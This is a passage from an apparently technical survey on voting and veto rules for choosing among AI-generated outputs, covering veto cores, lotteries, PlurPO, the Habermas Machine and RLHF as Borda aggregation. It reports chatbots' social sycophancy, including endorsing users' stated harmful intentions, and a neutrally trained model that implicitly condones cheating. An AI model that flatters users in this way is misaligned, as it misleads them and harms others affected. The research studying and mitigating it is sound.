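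In 175 cases there was a response that nobody rejected. In 150 of them, the majority threshold also passed a response that somebody rejected. The disapproval veto core did so in 154 and the approval-weighted core in 132. The Smith set never passed a rejected response in these cases, but in seven of the 319 cases it passed one that less than half the participants accepted. Applying the approval-weighted core first and then the Smith set avoided all three kinds of failure, which is mathematically guaranteed.

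When everyone's veto power was doubled, a response passed in 31 cases even though it would have been blocked if some of the people who rejected it had not taken part. Objectors who don't share the others' ranking enlarge the electorate without adding to the others' veto, which dilutes it. Under the approval-weighted core, an objector's participation never helps a response pass in this way.

These figures show that the reasons for excluding a response conflict fairly often on real ballots. They don't show that any of the rules leads to better answers, because the "failures" are departures from the paper's own principles. The paper also assumes that people report their views truthfully, which is reasonable for CoVal, whose participants were not choosing an answer they would have to live with. In a real dispute, people would have a reason to reject a tolerable draft to help their favourite,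 and the paper doesn't establish how well its rules would work then. Unlike a rule that lets any one person block a draft, a proportional veto limits the damage one person can do, because a lone objector can block a draft only if there are about as many drafts as voters.

### Mixtures that everyone accepts

Sometimes every option has an objector but a mixture of them has none. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study lotteries, which select each option with a fixed probability. For example, a company could route 90% of its traffic to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a very robust one. Each stakeholder gives every option a value from 0 to 1 and accepts a lottery if its average value reaches a personal minimum. One of their examples has three stakeholders and three options:

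| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Each of the three options alone falls below someone's minimum, but a lottery that picks them with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% satisfies all three people. Nobody has to compare one person's values with another's, because the lottery only has to meet each person's own minimum. Such a lottery may not exist, though. For example, no lottery works if two people have different favourites and each insists on getting theirs at least 60% of the time.

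The organiser doesn't know the values and can only ask people whether they would accept a particular lottery. In Choo and colleagues' method, the organiser first asks a person about each option on its own. If the person accepts one and rejects another, a mixture of the two becomes acceptable at a single point, which the organiser can find by repeatedly halving the range. With m options, the organiser needs at most m − 1 of these turning points to work out every lottery the person would accept. To save questions, the algorithm proposes a lottery and finds a person's turning points only if that person rejects it.

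Leaving out constant factors, the number of questions in the worst case is

n² + n·m·log(1/ε)

where n is the number of stakeholders and ε is the size of the steps in which people's values and minimums are measured. For 20 people, four options and steps of 0.01, the formula gives about 960 questions, or 48 per person. No method that always gives the right answer can avoid a number of questions that grows in proportion to n. A version that picks stakeholders partly at random needs fewer questions on average, but mainly when there are far more stakeholders than options. Organisers can also save questions by starting with the people who seem hardest to satisfy, if they guess correctly who those are.

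Few people would answer 48 questions about percentages, so the method seems better suited to a handful of departments approving a product than to a public survey. It also works best for recurring decisions. If the school draws lots once between X and Y, somebody may have to live for years with a draft they would have rejected. The pupil with the medical condition can avoid that risk by setting the minimum at 1 and the value of the ban at 0, which makes any lottery with a chance of a ban unacceptable to them.

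### Training a model on vetoes

Vetoes can also shape how a model answers in general. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses them against social sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to take the user's side in personal matters. Its method, PlurPO, starts from a user's account of a conflict. A frozen copy of the model lists other people the advice could affect and keeps the three most relevant. For example, when a user asks whether to let AI write their conference reviews, these are the papers' authors, the area chair and the user's partner.

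The model being trained then writes ten responses. It writes some from the other people's points of view, because it would otherwise mostly agree with the user. The frozen copy judges whether each response supports the user or pushes back. It then plays each stakeholder, including the user, and accepts or vetoes the response. Training teaches the model to prefer a response that everyone accepts to one that anyone vetoes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose vetoes over adding up preferences to avoid a tyranny of the majority.

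In the first epoch, or round of training, 84.8% of the responses that clearly endorsed the user's action drew a veto from at least one simulated stakeholder, as did 83.7% of those that clearly challenged it. By the third epoch, these figures had fallen to 74.8% and 67.8%. The similar rates in the first epoch suggest that the stakeholders were not simply rewarding criticism of the user.

The method made models much less likely to side with users. Averaged over four models, the share of clear responses that endorsed a stated intention to do harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. On general requests for advice, the gap between the models' endorsement rate and that of human advisers shrank from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On posts from a Reddit forum where users ask if they were in the wrong, the models cleared 34.1% of the users whom the forum blamed, down from 75.0%. The trained model also blamed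 more users whom the forum had cleared.

Two comparisons, both with the small model Qwen3-8B, suggest that the vetoes themselves reduced how often the model endorsed the user. Without additional training, it endorsed the user in 82.6% of its clear responses to requests for advice. Telling it to consider other stakeholders reduced this to 68.1%, while training it on its own preferences between responses, without any stakeholders, raised it to 88.9%. With PlurPO, the rate was 48.6%, close to the human rate of 49.6%.

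The close match is partly due to tuning, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the settings on separate data to match the human rate. In a run without the final clean-up step, the endorsement rate dropped from 83.4% after one epoch to 70.1% after two and 45.0% after three, and they suspect it would keep falling. The larger gap in the evidence is that no real partner, friend or area chair judged the responses. The experiment shows that simulated vetoes can change a model's behaviour in a useful direction, but not that the people affected would accept its advice.

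### Who should have a veto?

The standard objection to giving everyone a veto is that nothing will get decided. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) trace it to James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who argued in the 1960s that unanimity ensures that every decision benefits some people and harms nobody, but can make decisions very difficult to reach. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) model one way this happens. The parties announce in advance the least they will accept in return for their vote, and some of these announcements become binding, which can delay agreement even though everyone would gain from settling sooner. An extreme case occurred without any bargaining when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first tried PlurPO on Llama 3.1 8B. The simulated stakeholders vetoed every response, so the model had nothing to learn from until the researchers changed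 the prompts and settings.

The problem gets worse as the group grows. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an online essay about powerful AI systems that would act on behalf of billions of people, argues that any action such a system could take would make things worse for someone, and so would doing nothing. A rule that allows only options that harm nobody would therefore rule out every option.

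Doing nothing should be scrutinized like any other choice. When a chatbot declines to answer, it leaves the user worse off, and it may do the same to other people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a model to stay neutral. When a user mentioned having cheated on his girlfriend, it told him that his feelings were valid and didn't address the cheating, which he could easily take as approval. The remedy is to put "no answer" or "keep the current rule" on the ballot, so that people can reject that option or rank it below an imperfect draft.

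More seriously, majority rule can require an AI system to harm a minority severely even when the majority barely cares. In the essay's main example, 51% of people agree about everything and would find it mildly pleasant if the AI system hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any system that always picks the Condorcet winner must then hurt them. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war or other bad consequences would deter a majority with such a weak preference, but a sufficiently powerful AI system could remove those risks. Settling votes by chance would force the majority to negotiate, but it would give the most bargaining power to the people who threaten the worst harm.

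The essay concludes that each person needs meaningful influence over what the system wants for them, and that a "Group AI", which simply does what a group wants, can't provide it. The argument assumes an AI system that has almost unlimited power and knows people's wishes perfectly, so it is little help in estimating how likely a vote on four chatbot answers is to cause harm. Its logic still applies to the pupil, whom a mildly annoyed majority can outvote.

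Veto cores help large minorities much more than small ones. A group of 49% can exclude just under half the list under the disapproval veto core and about 96% of it under the approval-weighted core. But when there are only four drafts, one pupil on a panel of 20 can block nothing under either rule. Protecting that pupil requires something else, such as a veto limited to certain grounds. The pupil could then veto a draft that prevents the use of a medical device but not one that is merely strict. Somebody would have to judge whether an objection qualifies, which is a real drawback, but it seems less serious than letting everyone block everything or letting a majority ignore a grave harm.

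For objections that don't qualify, the disapproval Smith set is a good compromise. One rejection is enough to remove a draft if there is another that everybody accepts. Otherwise, the objector has to outnumber those who disagree. This suits AI-generated drafts because the system can quickly write more in search of one that nobody rejects. A dishonest objector can still remove the majority's favourite, but only if the majority has already accepted the draft that replaces it.

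### When nothing survives

In the earlier example of 20 people, 12 reject all four drafts, with their rankings evenly spread, and the other eight accept all four. The schemes produce very different results in this case, and each needs its own backup plan.

| Scheme | Result | What the organiser needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback bargaining with impasse, or a single veto | No draft | A default that people knew about when they drew their lines |
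| Preference approval voting or fallback voting | All four drafts tie, with eight acceptances each | A minimum level of acceptance and a tie-break |
| Majority threshold or approval-weighted veto core | No draft | New drafts, and a default if those fail too |
| Disapproval veto core or disapproval Smith set | All four drafts pass | A majority threshold as an additional test |
| Lottery acceptable to all | No lottery | Different options |
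| Training on vetoes | No response to prefer | More varied responses, or leaving the prompt out |

Schemes that always return an output are more dangerous, because an organiser may not notice that most people reject the result. The disapproval veto core is one such scheme. It gives groups proportional veto power, which Moulin showed is the most they can have without sometimes excluding every candidate. It therefore always leaves at least one candidate, however unpopular.

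When a scheme returns nothing, it is usually sensible to change the list of options. Choo and colleagues argue that an organiser who has proof that no acceptable lottery exists should stop searching and add safer options. The organiser could instead settle for the lottery that the most people accept, but finding it is NP-hard even with full knowledge of everyone's values, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

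New drafts may also fail, so the organiser should set the number of rounds and the final default before the first vote. The default favours whoever likes it best, as the pupil's false claim to accept only Z showed. For the school, the default could be a temporary version of the most widely accepted draft, with an exception for medical devices and a date for a new vote. A deadlock would then not guarantee anyone their first choice, so people would have less reason to cause one.

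## Where do rankings come from when people cannot read every output?

An AI system can write hundreds of candidates in the time a person takes to rank four. The usual solution is to collect some judgements from each stakeholder, fit a model of that person's preferences, use the model to rank the new candidates, and apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this "virtual democracy" in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*.

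In the school example, the teacher might compare pairs of possible rules about homework, uniforms and tablets. A model of her preferences could then rank drafts of a phone rule she has never seen, provided she cares about the same things in phone rules as in the rules she compared.

A simple model describes each candidate by a list of features and gives the stakeholder a weight for each feature. Adding up the weighted features gives the candidate's value v to that person. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model predicts only a probability. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, one of the oldest of this kind, the chance that the person prefers x to y is

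Φ(v(x) − v(y))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two candidates of equal value give a chance of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's recorded choices most likely.

### Self-driving cars and donated food

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues built an early system of this kind, described in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million comparisons, roughly 14 each. The researchers fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's choices, then merged these into a single model of society's preferences that a car could use in an emergency, when there is no time to consult a million voters.

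The merging meant that many voting rules would choose the same winner, ties aside. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the candidate with the highest value in the summary model wins, or at least ties for first, under any rule that treats voters alike, treats candidates alike and never penalises a candidate for moving up a ballot. Plurality, Borda, Bucklin and Copeland all qualify.

This seems to settle which rule to use only because the summary has already removed the disagreements that make rules differ. The summary treats society as one person whose opinion varies slightly. For any two candidates, a ranking that places the more valuable one higher is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped, so majorities can never form a cycle. The 23 voters whose ballots gave three different winners under three rules could not appear in such a model. Kahng and colleagues note that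 the summary may lose a good deal of accuracy.

A summary is unnecessary when there are fewer voters and more time. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Choosing a recipient fairly may mean a longer drive. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each built a model of their own views. According to Kahng and colleagues, each person made about 100 comparisons between possible recipients, based on the type of donation and seven features, such as distance and the date of the last delivery. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, sometimes hundreds of them, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Staff see the recommendations with an explanation.

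When applied to past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they considered the combined algorithm fair. But Lee and colleagues found that the method of building a model may influence the beliefs people express through it. A predicted ballot may therefore depend partly on the questions asked, and people who approve of their own models may not notice this influence.

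### Which rules withstand prediction errors?

The food project's models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would still give the same result as people's true rankings.

They assume that each voter has their own true ranking and that the prediction varies randomly around it. If d is the number of pairs of candidates that the predicted ranking puts in the wrong order, its probability is

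φ^d / Z

where φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Mallows model. A small φ means accurate predictions. If the model orders neighbouring candidates correctly 90% of the time, φ is 1/9. For a person whose true ranking is X > Y > Z, it then predicts the whole ranking correctly about 80% of the time and puts Z above X only 2% of the time. Mistakes between close candidates are much more common than mistakes between distant ones.

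Kahng and colleagues prove that Borda is robust under this model. If one candidate's average score per voter is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that the predicted ballots reverse their order is at most ε^n, where n is the number of voters and ε can be arbitrarily small, though a smaller ε requires a larger lead. The required lead also depends on how far apart the candidates were when the accuracy was measured, because 90% accuracy is easier to achieve on candidates 30 places apart than on neighbours. The theorem is most useful for long lists, such as the list of food recipients. With four candidates, average Borda scores can differ by at most 3 points, which may be less than the required lead.

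The second result concerns rules that follow the majority's order whenever one-to-one majorities produce a complete ranking without ties or cycles. Copeland's rule and the Schulze method are among them. Kahng and colleagues prove that none of these rules is robust, by constructing ballots with clear margins on which prediction errors are likely to reverse two candidates. A smaller example shows how this can happen:

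| Number of people | True ballot |
|---|---|
| 530 | X > Y > Z |
| 470 | Y > Z > X |

X beats each of the others by 530 votes to 470. If a model predicts these ballots with φ = 1/9, it wrongly puts Y ahead of X on about 53 of the 530 ballots that rank X directly above Y. It makes the opposite mistake on only about 10 of the other 470, where Y is two places above X. Y therefore leads X by about 513 to 487 on the predicted ballots, and beats X in about 95% of such predictions. The reversal becomes more certain with more voters in the same proportions. Borda elects Y by 1,470 points to 1,060 on the true ballots, and almost certainly elects Y on the predicted ones too.

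Borda's result is stable here, but a majority would still prefer X. Robustness means only that predicting the ballots doesn't change the result, so even a rule that always elected Z would be perfectly robust. Robustness is a good reason to choose Borda only if we would accept the Borda winner on the true ballots.

Such reversals may also be less common in ordinary elections than in constructed ones. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) simulated elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters and measured how much the ballots could be randomly changed before the winner was likely to change. Copeland and Borda were the most robust of the five rules tested, while plurality and instant runoff tolerated about half as much noise when opinions were most dispersed. The theorem still holds, because it concerns what can happen on unfavourable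 ballots. But for a typical set of ballots, prediction errors are a weaker reason to avoid one-to-one comparisons than the theorem alone suggests.

### How the Habermas Machine picks a statement

The Habermas Machine is the most thoroughly tested system that selects text by predicted rankings. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind and describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It writes a statement that a small group can endorse on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

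Each member of the group, usually one of five, first writes a short opinion in private. One language model reads all the opinions and drafts group statements. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how much each member would like each draft. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe the selection, which has two levels:

1. The first model writes 16 statements. The second ranks all 16 for each member, and the Schulze method picks one winner from the predicted rankings.
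2. Repeating this produces four winners. The members rank these four themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's statement from their real ballots.

For a group of five, the reward model makes 80 predictions to produce one finalist and 320 to produce all four. The members read four of the 64 statements.

After the vote, the members write criticisms of the winning statement. The system drafts revised statements in response, and one is selected in the same way as before. Finally, the members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

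The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings of four statements. *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer that draws on the paper's supplement, describes how the researchers split these rankings into pairs and trained a fairly small model (1.4 billion parameters) to give the preferred statement in each pair a higher score. The model takes the question, one person's opinion and one statement, and returns a score. It needs no ballots from the person whose ranking it predicts, only a paragraph of text. This makes it much quicker to use than the food project's models, but a vague paragraph gives it little to base a prediction on.

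### The Schulze method step by step

The Schulze method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it resolves the cycle by comparing chains of victories:

1. For each pair of candidates, count how many voters prefer each one. The candidate with more votes wins the pair, and its number of votes is the strength of the win.
2. Look for chains that lead from one candidate to another through wins. A chain is only as strong as its weakest win.
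3. For each pair, compare the strongest chain from the first candidate to the second with the strongest chain back. The candidate with the stronger chain ranks higher.
4. The winner is the candidate that no other candidate outranks.

In the 23-voter example, A beats B with 12 votes, B beats C with 13, and C beats A with 15.

| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain back | Ranks higher |
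|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A → B: 12 | B → C → A: 13 | B |
| A and C | A → B → C: 12 | C → A: 15 | C |
| B and C | B → C: 13 | C → A → B: 12 | B |

B wins. A beats B directly, but by the narrowest majority in the cycle, and B's indirect route to A is stronger.

Tessler and colleagues chose the method because it is independent of clones, and the explainer gives resistance to strategic voting as a second reason. Clones are the more obvious concern here because one model writes all 16 statements from the same opinions.

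### What the trial found

The study involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators had training and could earn a generous bonus for writing the preferred statement, but they were not professionals. The other members saw one statement from each source and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

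That is a modest advantage over amateurs, but it shows that a statement can satisfy people even though none of them chose it from the longer list. The machine's larger practical advantage is speed. It wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

The criticism round helped more. Across three further samples, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a later version just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 participants. Groups ranked revisions by a machine that had read the criticisms above statements by one that had not.

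Members' own views also moved closer together. The gap between a group's majority and minority shares on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. In the first sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Views did not converge in this way when 372 other participants only read and rated one another's opinions. They did converge in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation itself rather than the use of a machine.

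Tessler and colleagues checked for bias against minorities by turning the texts into numerical representations and measuring how much each side's opinions contributed to the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. So the criticisms gave minorities somewhat more than proportional influence, even though the voting rule makes no special provision for them.

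The team then repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Agreement rose by a similar amount. On some questions, opinion across the groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The replication was not independent, and it left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears.

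*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a follow-up essay, reports that when researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, the simulated election proved the most important for producing statements that people endorsed. The reward model also predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model from 2024 that the researchers had only given instructions. Gemini did better than chance, but training on real rankings mattered more than size. Newer models may well predict better, but anyone who plans to use a general chatbot to predict voters' rankings should run the same test first.

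### A majority rule for finding common ground

Chooi and colleagues doubt that the Schulze method is the right rule for a machine that looks for common ground. The method elects whatever statement a slight majority prefers to every alternative, however strongly a minority objects. The trial found that minorities influenced the statements on average across many groups, but this doesn't guarantee that a minority in any particular group will have influence.

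In one example, the model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, and slightly more than half prefer the insult to them. Because the voting method is independent of clones, the 99 neutral statements count as one candidate, and the insult wins. Independence of clones protects the list against accidental copies, but it also means the result doesn't reflect that the insult was a rare and extreme output.

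Chooi and colleagues build their alternative on Moulin's veto core, under which a group with 1% of the voters can block a statement only if all its members prefer more than 99% of the alternatives. They measure that percentage by how likely the model is to write one of the preferred alternatives, rather than by counting alternatives on a short list. If 99% of the model's output is neutral, any group with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult. Adding copies of a rejected statement to the list also no longer protects it.

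The drawback is that a minority's power now depends on how often the model produces each kind of output. If the model wrote insults half the time, the minority would need to be much larger to block one. Chooi and colleagues accept that the model's distribution of outputs must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest using a politically moderate base model or a model that answers from the viewpoints of randomly drawn voters.

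In the researchers' experiments, the Schulze method and plurality sometimes picked statements that sizeable groups could block. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly usually did well, but they did clearly worse than the researchers' algorithm when they had poor information about the population. ChatGPT generated both the statements and the preferences, so these results compare selection methods but don't show how real groups would react.

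*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the trial's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Members of the trial groups never spoke to one another. The lack of conversation seems tolerable when a group is settling the wording of a statement, but it matters more if the members then have to work together on a policy.

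### Predicting the crowd instead of each person

An approach that needs fewer resources is to predict the group's ranking directly. Hitzig and colleagues tested this in a follow-up study for CoVal, using criteria that participants had written and rated for each prompt. For example, one criterion might be that a response on universal basic income cites real pilot schemes. The full version of their method scores a response by adding up the average ratings of the criteria it meets, giving somewhat more weight to criteria that more people rated. A shorter version counts how many of up to four widely supported criteria the response meets.

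The study covered 140 prompts and had 982 participants, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. Participants ranked three responses to each prompt: the crowd's earlier favourite, a rewrite guided by the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful.

When participants preferred one of two responses, they preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score predicted the crowd's preferences better, matching its order on 75% of pairs in the full version and 76% in the short one. The match with individual choices is lower partly because participants disagree. If 65% of people prefer one response, a single score for everyone can match at most 65% of individual choices, even when it gets the crowd's order right.

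Hitzig and colleagues derived the crowd's order by averaging each response's position over all the participants, which amounts to a Borda count. So the 75% figure measures how well the score predicts a Borda result. The score's agreement with a Schulze ranking of the same ballots could be higher or lower.

A score that orders 75% of pairs correctly may pick the right winner more or less than 75% of the time. With three responses there are three pairs, and the score usually got two or all three right. If the crowd's order is A > B > C, the predictions A > C > B and B > A > C each get one pair wrong, but only the second gets the winner wrong. An organiser who wants a single output should measure how often the predicted winner matches the crowd's.

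Predicting the crowd's score directly also discards the individual ballots, so nobody can apply a different rule later or check whether a minority would veto the result. This method seems best suited to narrowing a long list before people vote on what is left.

### Simulated people and uneven errors

Language models can also simulate stakeholders from a description or a sample of their writing. PlurPO was trained on vetoes simulated this way, and *Lark* simulates its stakeholders the same way. The number of simulations needed is no longer a serious obstacle. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study a system that consults simulated individuals when a user asks a contentious question and combines their views into an answer. They prove that a random sample can approximately represent a much larger population, and that the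 sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of the population. For each question, the system needs to consult only a few of the simulations, perhaps 10 out of 1,000.

However, the guarantee for real people weakens as the simulations differ more from the people they represent. Kraiczy and colleagues tested how well the chosen simulations represented the whole pool of simulations on political questions and personal advice. Their method did better than random selection and a standard clustering method, but they had no human ratings to compare it with, so the test did not measure how accurately the simulations represented real people.

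How much inaccuracy matters depends on whose ballots the errors affect. The follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine warns that language models may be less accurate for people who write most naturally in non-standard English or another language. Suppose 100 people vote on two drafts. Sixty prefer X, including a group of 30 whose writing the model often misreads, and forty prefer Y. In both rows below, the model predicts 88% of the ballots correctly:

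| Where the 12% of errors fall | Predicted votes for X | Predicted votes for Y |
|---|---|---|
| On everyone at random | About 58 | About 42 |
| On 12 of the 30 people in the group | 48 | 52 |

Random errors move votes in both directions and mostly cancel out. They narrow X's lead but make X lose less than 1% of the time, and with 1,000 people in the same proportions they would almost never do so. Errors within the group all move votes from X to Y, so adding people in the same proportions doesn't help. Borda doesn't help either, because with two candidates it is the same as a majority vote. The proof by Kahng and colleagues doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that predictions are equally accurate for everyone and that errors are independent.

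The model's average accuracy is 88% even though it is right about only 60% of the people in the group, because it is right about everyone outside it. Organisers should therefore collect some real rankings from each group and report the model's accuracy group by group. They should also check which way the errors go, because the same error rate might have made little difference if the 30 people had been evenly divided between X and Y.

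The essay suggests that a system could account for uncertainty in its predictions. This can help in general, but it would make matters worse here. Suppose the model correctly assigns only 60% confidence to its prediction for each person in the group and splits each of their votes 0.6 to 0.4. The group's 30 votes for X become 15.6 for X and 14.4 for Y, and Y wins by 54.4 to 45.6. The uncertain votes nearly cancel out, so the people whose votes the model predicts least accurately have the least influence on the result.

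The essay's other suggestions suit this problem better. The system could ask people for more information when it is unsure of their preferences, or show them their predicted rankings and let them make corrections, as Habermolt does. Both take some of the time that prediction was meant to save, but the organiser can spend it on the people whose ballots are most likely to be wrong. In this example, asking the 30 members of the group to choose between the two drafts would restore X's majority.

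## Does training on pairwise preferences already rank outputs this way?

In theory, the standard way of training a chatbot on human comparisons ranks outputs in the same order as a Borda count. The proof assumes conditions that real training only partly meets, and separate pairwise comparisons carry less information than full rankings.

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's choices between two outputs for the same prompt. Developers who collect longer rankings often split them into pairs. The reward model gives each output y a score r(y), usually on the assumption that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the chance that someone prefers y to z is

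exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other, and an output that scores 1 point higher has a chance of about 73%. The developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, then train the chatbot to write high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

### Why the scores follow Borda

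The theorem concerns a single prompt and makes four assumptions:

- There are enough comparisons to show exactly what share of people prefer each output to each other one.
- The reward model can give each output any score, whatever scores the others get.
- The two outputs in a comparison are independent draws from the same pool.
- The best-fitting scores are finite.

Let B(y) be the chance that a random person prefers y to a random output from the pool, with ties counting as half. Then y gets a higher score than z exactly when B(y) is greater than B(z). If every output is equally common in the pool, B is the Borda count on a different scale.

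The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change to one output's score can't improve the fit, so the derivative with respect to that score is zero. This gives

B(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

In other words, the fitted model correctly predicts each output's overall success rate. The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with it, so an output with a higher B always has a higher score.

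*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) states the theorem for RLHF.

In the earlier example, three people rank X > Y > Z and two rank Y > Z > X. Borda elects Y by 7 points to 6, although three of the five put X first. If each pair comes up equally often, the model's fitted scores are about 0.31 for Y, 0 for X and −1.24 for Z. The model predicts that people prefer Y to X 58% of the time, but 60% prefer X. It gets this pair wrong because Y's unanimous win over Z raises Y's score.

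### The pool of outputs matters

For a chatbot, the pool is usually whatever a language model tends to write. If Z makes up a share q of the pool in the five-person example, Y's lead over X is

B(Y) − B(X) = 0.5q − 0.1

Y therefore scores higher than X if Z makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and lower if Z makes up less. A developer who samples from a different model, or filters out weak answers before collecting comparisons, can reverse the order of the two best answers even if nobody's preferences change. Near-copies can have the same effect because they also change the make-up of the pool.

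The comparisons also have to be spread evenly across pairs. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the theorem for the case where every pair is compared equally often, and notes that the theorem may fail otherwise. LMArena, the site that ranks language models, deliberately compares some pairs more often than others but corrects for this by giving those comparisons less weight.

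The last stage of training doesn't simply select the output with the highest score. In the ideal case, Halpern and colleagues explain, the new chance of writing y is proportional to

(old chance of y) × exp(t·r(y))

where t sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If X, Y and Z start out equally likely in the five-person example, t = 1 gives Y a chance of about 51%, and t = 10 gives it about 95%. A small lead in the scores can become near-certainty. But an output that was very rare before training may stay rare even if it has the highest score.

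Developers can also change the voting rule unintentionally, through a step that looks like cleaning up noisy data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Training then follows Copeland's rule, which counts one-to-one victories. This change determines whether a majority's favourite wins, and it favours X in the five-person example.

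How good the Borda order is depends on what people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual cases, it matches the order of average benefit if individual benefits vary around the average in the same way for every output. Their counterexample is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts poorer ones a great deal.

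### What pairwise totals hide

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give two profiles over six options that produce exactly the same pairwise totals. In the first, 60% of people rank the options a > b > c > d > e > f, and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, ten groups of 10% each submit one of these ballots, written from best to worst:

abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb

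In both profiles, exactly 60% of people prefer the alphabetically earlier option in every pair. The ballots are otherwise very different:

| Option | First places, profile 1 | First places, profile 2 | Last places, profile 1 | Last places, profile 2 | Average Borda points, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 3.0 |
| b | 0% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 2.8 |
| c | 0% | 20% | 0% | 30% | 2.6 |
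| d | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 2.4 |
| e | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 2.2 |
| f | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 2.0 |

In the first profile, 40% of people rank option f first, while in the second, everyone ranks it fourth. A reward model fitted to the pairwise totals gives f the same score in both cases, however many comparisons it is trained on.

Plurality, which counts first places, distinguishes the two profiles. The winner is a in both, but f falls from second in the first profile to joint last in the second. Counting last places can change the winner. Under antiplurality, b, c, d and e tie in the first profile, while f wins in the second, where nobody ranks it last.

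Like the Bradley–Terry model, Borda, Copeland, Minimax and the Schulze method give the same result for both profiles, because they need only pairwise totals. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the ranking is for. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a user who tries the top three language models on a leaderboard. In the second profile, a, b and c include everyone's favourite, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

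They propose that no more than 1/k of users should prefer any one excluded model to everything in the top k. With k = 3, the first profile breaks this limit, because 40% prefer f to a, b and c. Their method approximately meets the limit, but the number of comparisons each user has to make grows roughly in proportion to k. In simulations based on LMArena data, the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes broke the limit, and their method came much closer to meeting it.

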